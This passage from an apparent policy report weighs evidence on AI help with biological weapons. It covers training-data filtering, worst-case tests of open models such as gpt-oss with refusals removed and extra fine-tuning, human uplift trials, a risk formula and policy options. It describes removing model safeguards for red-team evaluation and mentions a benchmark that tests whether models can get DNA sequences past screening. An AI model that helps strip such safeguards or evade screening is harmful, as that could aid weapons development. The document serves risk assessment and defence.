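O'Brien and colleagues also concede that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They expect collecting good training material to be harder. The WMDP data, a fairly harmless substitute, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Later results are less reassuring about filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters, with medical knowledge standing in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and measured how much medical text a model then needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did. After filtering alone, the largest model needed only 100,000 tokens. When they also trained it against the medical material at regular intervals during pretraining, it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size, from only threefold for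 the smallest model.

The 100,000 tokens in *DETER* and the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance* are compatible because the studies tested different abilities. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which partly means picking up vocabulary and style, and a model can do that quickly. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to specific questions about hazardous biology, which require particular facts. Medicine is also a much broader subject, so some of it probably survives any filter. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the pretraining data for Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, and all their methods somewhat reduced the model's ability in ordinary biology.

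Filtering training data can also weaken refusals. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering whole documents as effective and robust for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, but it also cites findings that a model which has seen less undesirable material can be harder to train to refuse correctly. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small number of documents, than for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. A developer worried about weapons would accept weaker refusals, because a model that answers without the relevant knowledge is less dangerous than one that has the knowledge and can be altered to share it.

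Filtering only some hazardous material out of a model's training data may achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction.

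### Testing with refusals switched off

If refusals can be removed and knowledge mostly can't, a capability test of an open model should measure what it knows without its refusals. In the gpt-oss study, one of OpenAI's tests asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of gpt-oss prepared for release scored 0 because it refused. After Wallace and colleagues altered the model and trained it further, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. Some of the gain came from the extra training, but the score of 0 didn't measure what the model knew.

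Wallace and colleagues wanted to find the worst that an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They assumed a skilled team with a computing budget of millions of dollars that could improve an existing model but not build one as good. They made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused and another that they also trained to do as well as possible on biology, with access to web browsing. They compared the second version with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and got around the Chinese models' refusals where necessary.

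| Test | Biology-trained gpt-oss compared with the Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Significantly better than all three |
| Four SecureBio benchmarks, on average | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing; the other two not tested |

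The biology-trained gpt-oss scored lower than OpenAI's closed o3 on every internal test except practical knowledge, where it scored one point higher. None of the models reached the expert baseline for correcting errors in published protocols. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was below its "High" threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and that releasing it would add little to what other open models already offered. Outside reviewers, including SecureBio and the testing organisation METR, made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11.

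With refusals removed, no Chinese model stood out as more dangerous than the American one, gpt-oss. However, the comparison was uneven, because Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss, but not the Chinese models, extra biology training and browsing. They acknowledge that this underestimates the Chinese models' worst-case capabilities, so those models' scores are a minimum. The bias strengthens OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, since the Chinese models came close even without the extra help.

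If the gpt-oss study had left refusals on, its comparison would have favoured the Chinese models, which refuse less. Most of its biology tests used harmless questions that hardly any model refused, so the effect would have been largely confined to the test about biological threats. That test is the closest to weapons work, so an error there matters most.

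## Has help from a Chinese model been shown to make a novice more able?

No published trial has shown that help from a Chinese model makes a novice more able. Reflection appears to have run the only trial in which people used a Chinese model, and it had 20 participants and no group working without AI. In better-controlled trials by other researchers, mostly with American models, AI helped novices a great deal in answering questions at a computer, improved written attack plans in some trials but not others, and made little measurable difference in a laboratory.

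### What an uplift trial needs

People using a model may achieve much less than the model does alone, so an uplift trial has to measure what the people achieve. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices access to several leading models and set them questions from existing biology benchmarks. On MBCT, the test of routine laboratory knowledge, novices using models scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%.

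A trial also needs a group that does the same task without the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this design, which AI researchers borrowed from medicine. Without this group, nobody can tell whether a good plan came from the model, a web search or the participant's own talent. The group is easy to spoil. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that people in the group without the model may use commercial chatbots after hours, and that participants who know each other may share what they learn.

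Finally, the participants need a task of the right difficulty that experts can grade, preferably without knowing who had help. If nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, the scores will be too similar to show what the model contributed.

### Kimi K3 against Beam

Before releasing Beam, Reflection worked with an outside company to recruit people with no science or technology background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting, without being told the models' names. Each participant had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a past pandemic virus, relying only on their assigned model. Scientists have already reconstructed this virus and described it in print. Nobody in the study entered a laboratory.

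The company Nemesys Insights built the marking scheme with two outside specialists. Fourteen pass-or-fail indicators, weighted by importance, made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far a plan progressed correctly through the stages in order. One specialist marked the plans.

| | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Mean score | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
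| Participants who scored zero | 8 | 9 |
| Highest score | 56 | About 4 |

One participant's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi group's total. Judging from the mean, the only other Kimi user who scored above zero got about 10. Without the top scorer, the group's mean falls from 6.6 to about 1.1.

The difference between the models could easily be chance. Randomly splitting the same 20 scores into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least as large as the Kimi group's lead about 47% of the time. Reflection says the result is not statistically significant but still calls it evidence of a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam.

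### Does the trial show that neither model helps?

Reflection concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial supports part of that claim. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. They couldn't have scored lower without AI, so even without a control group, it is clear that the models gave them no gain that this marking scheme could detect. Neither model was enough to get a typical person with no scientific training above zero in five hours.

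The conclusion is much weaker for the other three participants, especially the one who scored 56. That person may have had unusual talent or persistence, or may have got knowledge from Kimi K3 that the others didn't. A comparison group with only internet access would have helped separate these explanations. Reflection treats the score as an outlier, which is reasonable when comparing averages. But few people would ever attempt such an attack, and biosecurity specialists worry about the exceptionally capable ones. With one such score among ten Kimi users, the true share of users who would reach it could be anywhere from about 2% to 40% (the 95% Wilson interval).

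Even if everyone in a control group of ten had scored zero, two scorers out of ten in the Kimi group would not have shown that Kimi helped, because a split at least that favourable to Kimi would arise by chance about 24% of the time. Four of the ten Kimi users would have had to score before chance became an unlikely explanation.

The trial may have measured the models' refusals as well as their knowledge. The two models scored almost the same on the human pathogen benchmark, but Beam refuses far more hazardous requests. Some Beam users may have scored zero because the model refused their requests. Reflection doesn't report how often either model refused a participant, or whether it tried to get past refusals. If it didn't try, the scores may understate what a determined user would get from either model.

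Other features of the trial limit what it can show in either direction. Unlike a real attacker, participants had no web access beyond their model. Because the marking scheme leaves out hazardous details, a plan could score well and still lack something essential. Reflection had an interest in the result, because low scores for both models helped to justify releasing Beam. Reflection presents the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

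### Attack plans with and without AI

Trials with an internet-only group have produced conflicting results on written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early RAND trial that used models from summer 2023. RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with the internet and a language model. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64).

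Anthropic got a different result two years later in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. People who used Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes. Gupta and colleagues list the gains as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

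These trials were also small, with eight to ten people per group, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of developers' tests. But unlike the Beam trial, they included a group without AI and used a model with its safeguards off. The trials also led Anthropic to give Opus 4 its stricter ASL-3 protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

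Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial of an unnamed model before its release. The 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those assigned to biology or chemistry had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some worked only with a search engine, some had the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorism and security scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI.

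They found no material uplift for biological weapons. For chemical weapons, people who revised their plans with the model improved the operational side, such as avoiding detection, but not the science, and the overall gain fell short of the threshold. Only the gain for radiological weapons met it. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction at least as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD in 19% of the biology plans and 69% of the chemistry plans. Expert-level answers therefore did not reliably lead to better plans, which is a reason for caution about taking Chinese models' high benchmark scores as evidence of uplift.

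A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared both in plans written with the model and in plans revised with it. "No material uplift" therefore doesn't mean the model gave no help. The result also doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, because the models, participants and scoring all differed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer-based and laboratory studies.

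### Questions and design tasks at a computer

The largest gains come from the trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, including researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did coding and design tasks, each in only one of those two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest task.

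| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| HPCT (human pathogens) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| MBCT (general laboratory work) | Not stated | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| *ABC-Bench*, dividing a DNA sequence into pieces | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The paper reports that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. Across all the tests, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. That is still a large gain, and on VCT and HPCT it meant that people without scientific training scored higher than the specialists.

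The long virology task was the exception. Everyone working on it received the paper that described the method, so they had to read it but didn't have to find it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that this erased the advantage. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice comes from finding and sorting information, and that value shrinks when the novice already has a good source.

Participants in the trial could switch freely between o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini Deep Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and "a range of other models". The others may have included a Chinese model, but the overall gain can't be attributed to any single model. The strongest Chinese models of 2026 scored about 60% on HPCT, compared with an average of 41.1% for the models working alone in this trial. The two tests may not have used identical questions, but novices would probably gain at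 least as much on such tasks from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

On the questions in this trial, a permissive model would have helped a novice about as much as a better-guarded one from mid-2025. Among participants who used AI, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble getting past the models' safeguards, although all the models named in the paper are American. That figure is based on participants' notes, and many of the benchmark questions are harmless enough that a model would answer them anyway.

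### Work at the bench

Laboratory trials have found much less. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues report the largest in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They tried to learn techniques that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

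The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that block hazardous biology. Hong and colleagues blocked models from all other companies, so the results provide no direct evidence about DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM. Participants received no technical instruction and had to work out which materials to request. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each one came from.

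Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

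AI looks more helpful when partial progress is counted. On growing cells, the easiest of the three core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, designed after the main result was known, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If a novice had a 20% chance of success without AI, the central estimate would put their chance with AI at about 28%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. The data therefore fit a small hindrance, no effect or a considerable benefit, but probably not a fivefold or tenfold gain.

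Two smaller pilots add little evidence. Anthropic tested eight people on basic laboratory procedures in 2024 and saw no uplift, partly because everyone did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) found results consistent with uplift but had too few participants to measure it.

| Trial | People | Models | Group without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
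| Reflection, written plans | 20 | Kimi K3 and Beam | None | 17 of 20 scored zero |
| Anthropic, written plans | 8 to 10 per group | Claude 4 models | Internet only | Much higher scores with Claude |
| Gupta and colleagues, written plans | 527 | One unnamed model | Internet only | No material uplift in biology or chemistry |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 | Named American models and others | Internet only | Large gains on most tests |
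| Hong and colleagues, laboratory work | 153 | American only | Internet only | No significant difference in finishing the core tasks |

### How much does hands-on skill matter?

Whether better answers would lead to a working weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If weapons work depends heavily on such skill, any chatbot, Chinese or not, can give a beginner only limited help.

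Brent and McKelvey think safety assessments make too much of this barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. From these cases they list what makes such projects succeed, which they say language models can describe in words. They report that Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them accurate guidance on producing a live virus. But no novice acted on that guidance, so the conversations show what the models can explain, not what a beginner could do with it.

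The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that AI systems can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, citing evidence that o3 outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. That evidence also comes from written questions, not lab work.

Hong and colleagues see a gap between benchmark scores and practical usefulness in their laboratory trial. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone work taught them things that text did not. People who used AI also became less confident over time that it was helping, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped. But more than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task that experts had expected to be difficult because it relies on skills usually taught in person. This suggests that tacit knowledge may be less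 of a bottleneck than many people assume, and Anthropic read its own small pilot as a hint of the same thing.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Evidence that beginners can learn laboratory skills without a teacher means that more people could attempt such work, but it doesn't mean that AI enables them. In Anthropic's pilot, the internet was enough for the tasks, so the model had nothing to add. Brent and McKelvey could be right that the barrier is low even if the uplift from any one model is small. AI would matter most for problems that can be solved with advice an ordinary search doesn't provide.

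Some of the failures in the laboratory trial came from errors of knowledge and reasoning, which better models may correct. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials for the assembly task. On a related planning task in *ABC-Bench*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every attempt in 2026. A repeat of the trial with current models, Chinese or American, might therefore show more uplift on the assembly task, though the manual difficulties might remain.

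### The missing trials from Chinese developers

The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 list shows a human uplift trial by Anthropic but none by DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. The list may be incomplete, since OpenAI published a study of AI help with biological threats, using human participants, in 2024. Ho and Berg's review from June 2025 found nothing from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Neither source covers Moonshot, and both predate Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Any of the four Chinese developers could have published a trial since then, though none of the later comparisons described here cites one.

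Outsiders could fill the gap without the developers' cooperation, because they can download most of the models. Finding enough participants would be harder. If 6.6% of novices complete a laboratory sequence with the internet alone, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, a new trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Using easier tasks or scoring partial progress would reduce the number needed. For this reason, the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends splitting a procedure into independent parts that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one.

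## What does each kind of result imply for the risk?

Refusal rates, benchmark scores and human trials each inform a different part of the risk, and a short formula keeps the parts separate. Suppose someone is trying to make a weapon and asks a model for help:

added risk per attempt = *p* × (*w* − *b*)

Here *p* is the chance of getting an answer, *w* is the chance that the attempt succeeds with the answer, and *b* is the chance that it succeeds without one. The formula assumes that someone the model refuses does as well as someone who never asked. The overall chance of success is then *pw* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and subtracting *b* leaves *p*(*w* − *b*).

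The added risk is zero if the model never answers or if its answers don't help. A refusal test measures only *p*, the chance that the model answers.

### Three invented cases

Nobody knows the real values, so every number in this example is invented. Say that 10 in 10,000 attempts succeed without any model.

| Invented model | Chance of an answer | Successes per 10,000 with an answer | Added successes per 10,000 attempts | Added beyond an existing open model |
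|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything, adds nothing | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Capable, hosted, mostly refuses | 5% | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The same capable model with open weights | 100% | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The model that answers everything would do worst on a refusal test, but it adds no risk because its answers are useless. The capable hosted model adds 0.05 × (50 − 10), or 2 successes per 10,000 attempts. If its developer publishes the weights, users can remove the refusals, and the model then adds 40 successes per 10,000 attempts with no change in its knowledge.

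The last column gives the marginal risk. If an open model that raises success to 40 in 10,000 is already available, an attacker could use that one instead, so *b* should be 40 rather than 10. Publishing the new model's weights then adds 10 successes, compared with 40 if no such model were available. Offering it as a hosted service adds 0.5.

The formula covers a single attempt, but total risk also depends on how many people try and how much damage a successful attempt would do. A model could increase the number of attempts just by making the task look easier than it is.

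### What a test result changes

The risk a finding implies depends on whether the user is a casual user who asks one model through an ordinary app, a determined novice who will spend weeks and try several models, or a trained group that includes scientists and someone who can alter a model.

A refusal finding changes *p*, mostly for the casual user. If DeepSeek trained V3.1 to refuse 64.6% of hazardous requests, as Beam does, instead of 5.6%, the casual user's chance of an answer would fall from about 94% to 35%, cutting the added risk from that user by more than 60%. The determined novice could switch to a Mistral model and still get an answer about nine times in ten. The trained group would remove the refusals and be no worse off. But the casual user is the least likely to carry out months of laboratory work, so for a biological weapon *w* and *b* are both close to zero and the risk from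 that user was already small.

A benchmark result is evidence about *w*. A very low score suggests that *w* is about the same as *b* for everyone, because the model has nothing useful to add. A high score only shows that *w* could be higher than *b*. It is probably most informative about the trained group, whose members can ask the kind of precise questions that benchmarks contain, check the answers and act on them. But their *b* is already higher than a novice's, so the same answer may help them less.

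A trial estimates *w* − *b* directly, but only for people like its participants and only on the task they did. Most trials so far recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about trained groups. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. That would raise the invented baseline of 10 in 10,000 to 14, far below the 50 in the table. But a weapons project has many steps. If a model made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance of completing all five would rise more than fivefold. Hong and colleagues saw no sign of such compounding across their three core tasks, though so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed it.

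### Acting before anyone has shown uplift

The safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 are the best-known response to a model that might have a high *w*. The Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) requires stricter safeguards for any model that reaches a capability threshold. It also requires them if Anthropic has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so uncertainty alone can trigger them.

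Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 protections with Claude Sonnet 3.7 but could not do so with Claude Opus 4. When it announced the protections for Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. It might remove or adjust them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

The planning trial behind the decision shows how precautionary it was. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was a fivefold gain over the internet-only group, and Opus 4's gain was 2.53 times, about half that. They also found the threshold hard to interpret, because five times the internet-only baseline of 25% would be 125%, and Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores. They still concluded that the safeguards were largely justified, because the evidence couldn't rule out the danger.

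The formula shows why a developer might add safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being as dangerous as the capable one in the table and a 90% chance of adding nothing. Releasing it without safeguards would still add an expected 4 successes per 10,000 attempts, more than the capable model adds with its refusals in place.

Anthropic's protections reduce *p*. Classifiers, separate programs that monitor requests and replies as they happen, block help with long chains of weapons work. They don't aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. More than 100 security controls make it harder for outsiders to steal the weights and run the model without the classifiers. Both protections depend on Anthropic keeping the weights private, so a developer that publishes its weights can't offer equivalent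 protection.

Anthropic has since split its threshold into CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's definitions, describes a CB-1 model as one that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. According to the notes, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, had "likely crossed" CB-1. This is a stronger statement than the one about Opus 4, but it is still a judgement about what the model could do and doesn't show that anyone has used it this way.

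Other developers set different thresholds. Marshall and colleagues report that OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" biological and chemical capability, while Google placed Gemini 3 Pro at the alert level before its critical level. A Chinese model's classification would therefore depend partly on which developer's threshold an evaluator applied.

### How far behind are open and Chinese models?

If a hosted model withholds dangerous help, the protection lasts until an open model can give the same help. Two estimates from May 2026 suggest how long that takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models trailed the best closed models by about four months. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

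Epoch AI's estimate covers open models from any country, including American ones, while CAISI's compares Chinese models with American ones. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro matched models that were only about two months old. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on.

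Neither estimate measures weapons-related biology, and CAISI's may overstate the gap in scientific knowledge. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points below GPT-5.5 overall. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds. But on the two science benchmarks, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 96% against V4 Pro's 74% and 90%, so its odds were only about 1.3 and 2.7 times as high. Most of V4 Pro's deficit came from other subjects, such as cyber tasks and abstract reasoning.

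Virology scores also suggest a shorter lag. V4 Pro scored 52% on the text-only part of VCT, against a published 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released about five months before CAISI's test. But the two scores may not be directly comparable.

### Has an open model reached the May 2025 level?

Steven Adler, who previously led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, argued in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025), a week after the release of Opus 4, that other developers would match the model, some without its safeguards. He reasoned that Anthropic had no secret technique and that rivals with enough data and chips would catch up within months.

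The dates are now consistent with his view. Four to eight months after May 2025 is September 2025 to January 2026. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released about three months after Opus 4. The strongest Chinese models also score at least 43% on VCT, the published score for Opus 4.1 (Anthropic's update to Opus 4), though the same caution about comparing scores applies. Several open Chinese models have therefore likely reached Opus 4's general ability and biology knowledge.

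But that doesn't mean they would help a novice build a weapon, because Anthropic never established that Opus 4 would. A lag in months is also too coarse to show whether a model would warrant the stricter safeguards Anthropic applied to Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, helped less in the planning trial and did not get those safeguards. A Chinese model that matched the Claude models of May 2025 might resemble either one.

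An evaluator who applied Anthropic's May 2025 rule to GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro probably couldn't rule out that the model gives meaningful help with weapons. The rule would then require stricter safeguards, which the developers can't enforce on downloaded copies. If open models lag by the same amount on the newer threshold, they would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview between about late summer 2026 and the end of the year.

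Refusal rates are not evidence of whether a model has reached a capability threshold. This applies even to DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused the fewest hazardous requests of any model in BioTIER.

Three published evaluations come close to checking the inference directly, but none does. Anthropic tested R1 and R1-0528 and found no materially new risk, but those models date from 2025. OpenAI found that three Chinese models did about as well as its altered gpt-oss or worse, and it placed gpt-oss below its "High" threshold. But the Chinese models were also from 2025, and OpenAI gave them less help than it gave its own model. Reflection tested people using Kimi K3, a current model, but it measured whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, without comparing Kimi K3 to the internet.

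A direct check would repeat Anthropic's planning trial with a current Chinese model whose refusals the testers had removed, and compare the results with those of a group that had only internet access. Independent researchers could download the model, but they would need Anthropic's scoring rubric, which Ho and Berg note is unpublished. Ho and Berg also found that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model performs on another company's test.

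### What the evidence means for policy

Amodei's warning in February 2025 was about the models that would follow R1, not R1 itself. Clark made the warning more concrete when he told Congress that R1 had temporarily narrowed the American lead from 18 months to six and that DeepSeek had published no policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities. He asked for government testing of all frontier models, foreign and American, and for tighter export controls on chips. The later models are now out, and they have the knowledge that the warning anticipated. The best reply is that the warning was about more than knowledge, and laboratory trials have not yet shown that any model's answers turn novices into capable experimenters. Export controls could slow DeepSeek, but they would leave much of the problem in place because they would not affect capable, permissive models from elsewhere, such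 as Inkling 1T.

Adler gives three reasons why a company like DeepSeek worries him: anyone can download its models, nobody can enforce safeguards on them, and the developer is outside American jurisdiction. Beam, gpt-oss and Inkling share the first two features, so only jurisdiction is specific to foreign models. Adler partly acknowledges this, saying that other groups could release such a model too. He also concedes that Anthropic may be mistaken about the danger, since few people want to cause mass harm and laboratory materials may be harder to get than scientific advice, but he thinks it unwise to count on this. He proposes compulsory testing with a minimum testing period, which would cover American developers, and agreements between the major powers, which would be needed to cover developers elsewhere.

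SecureBio argues that the most permissive capable model sets the floor for everyone. Marshall and colleagues write that an attacker need only find "the most capable model with the most permissive policy", so a leading model's 96% refusal rate matters much less if a comparable model refuses 6%. In the formula, the permissive model raises *b* for every other model. The argument is weakest on the word "capable", because an attacker would choose a model with good answers over one that refuses slightly less but gets more wrong. The floor therefore depends on both *p* and *w*, and BioTIER measures only *p*.

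Reflection thinks that one more open model adds little risk. Under its safety framework, a "Limited" rating means that a model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Beam received that rating for both biological and chemical weapons. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reached the same conclusion about Inkling after tests by four outside organisations and a study in which the company trained the model to bring out its worst-case capabilities. Thinking Machines added that showing a model doesn't extend the frontier of dangerous capabilities isn't enough, because a model that is easier to obtain or customise could still make existing capabilities easier to use.

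This reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker who can already download GLM-5.2 gains almost nothing from an equally capable Beam. It can fail when evaluators apply it repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that they approve any release that adds no more than 5 successes per 10,000 attempts to what existing models offer. Eight releases in a row could then raise the total from 10 to 50 without any one of them looking dangerous. A developer can correctly answer that withholding its own model wouldn't stop the others, but that is a reason for common rules, not evidence that the total is safe. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as internet access without AI, would show the accumulated change.

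Other critics doubt that knowledge tests reveal much about weapons. Ho and Berg describe two of their objections, the importance of hands-on skill and the need for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other barriers, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

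How much these barriers reduce a model's effect depends on who can overcome them. Suppose that only 1 person in 100 could get the equipment and do the practical work, and that a model raises the chance of planning it correctly from 10% to 50%. If the two are independent, success rises from 10 to 50 in 10,000. The physical barrier makes success rarer, but the gain is still fivefold, as in the table. If the people who can do the practical work already know the science, however, they have little to learn from the model, and the barrier cancels most of its effect. The critics' case is therefore strongest if laboratory access and knowledge nearly always go together, and weaker if many people have a laboratory but lack the relevant expertise. No published trial has measured how many such people there are.

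### Which measures fit which diagnosis?

If the main problem is missing refusals, the remedy has to lower *p*. If it is capability, the remedy has to lower *w* or stop the model from spreading.

| Measure | What it changes | Whom it affects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared refusal standard | *p*, on models as released | Casual users, and novices who would switch models | People who alter open models |
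| Filters on hosted services | *p*, on that service | Everyone using the service | Downloaded copies |
| Filtering the training data | *w* | Everyone, including people who alter the model | Information the user finds elsewhere |
| Deciding not to publish weights | *p*, for people who would have altered the model | Determined novices and trained groups | Models that are already public |
| Screening DNA orders | *w* and *b* | Anyone who orders DNA, with or without AI | Chemical weapons |

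A shared refusal standard would do the most to narrow the gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic that the 2025 tests exposed, but it would also hinder researchers with legitimate reasons to ask. Marshall and colleagues would exempt verified scientists from the dual-use refusals, though they acknowledge that people could share or fake credentials, and that verifying someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions.

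If the worry is trained groups using open models with expert-level knowledge, filtering the training data and deciding more carefully whether to publish weights could help, but a refusal standard would be the wrong remedy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers decide how open to make a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context, rather than on ideology or precedent. The decision matters most for a model that is clearly ahead of what people can already download. In the invented table, hosting the capable model instead of publishing its weights prevents 38 extra successes per 10,000 attempts (40 − 2) if no comparable open model exists, but only 9.5 (10 − 0.5) if one does. The same rule would therefore restrict a leading model more than one that catches up, whichever country it came from.

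DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for dangerous sequences, would reduce the risk whether it comes from capability or missing refusals. Suppose screening stopped half of all attempts that would otherwise succeed. Success with the capable open model would fall from 50 to 25 in 10,000, success without it would fall from 10 to 5, and the added risk would fall from 40 to 20. Screening would work whether the attempt relied on an altered Chinese model, an altered American one or a textbook. In its discussion of biological risk, Anthropic welcomed American plans to strengthen this screening. The checks would have to keep improving, though, since Kimi K3 averaged 46.2% on the *ABC-Bench* task that tests whether a model can get a sequence past them.

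DNA screening doesn't address chemical weapons, for which controls on precursor chemicals would have to serve the same purpose. There is also much less evidence on both refusals and knowledge for chemical weapons than for biological ones, so nobody can yet tell whether missing refusals or the models' knowledge should worry policymakers more.
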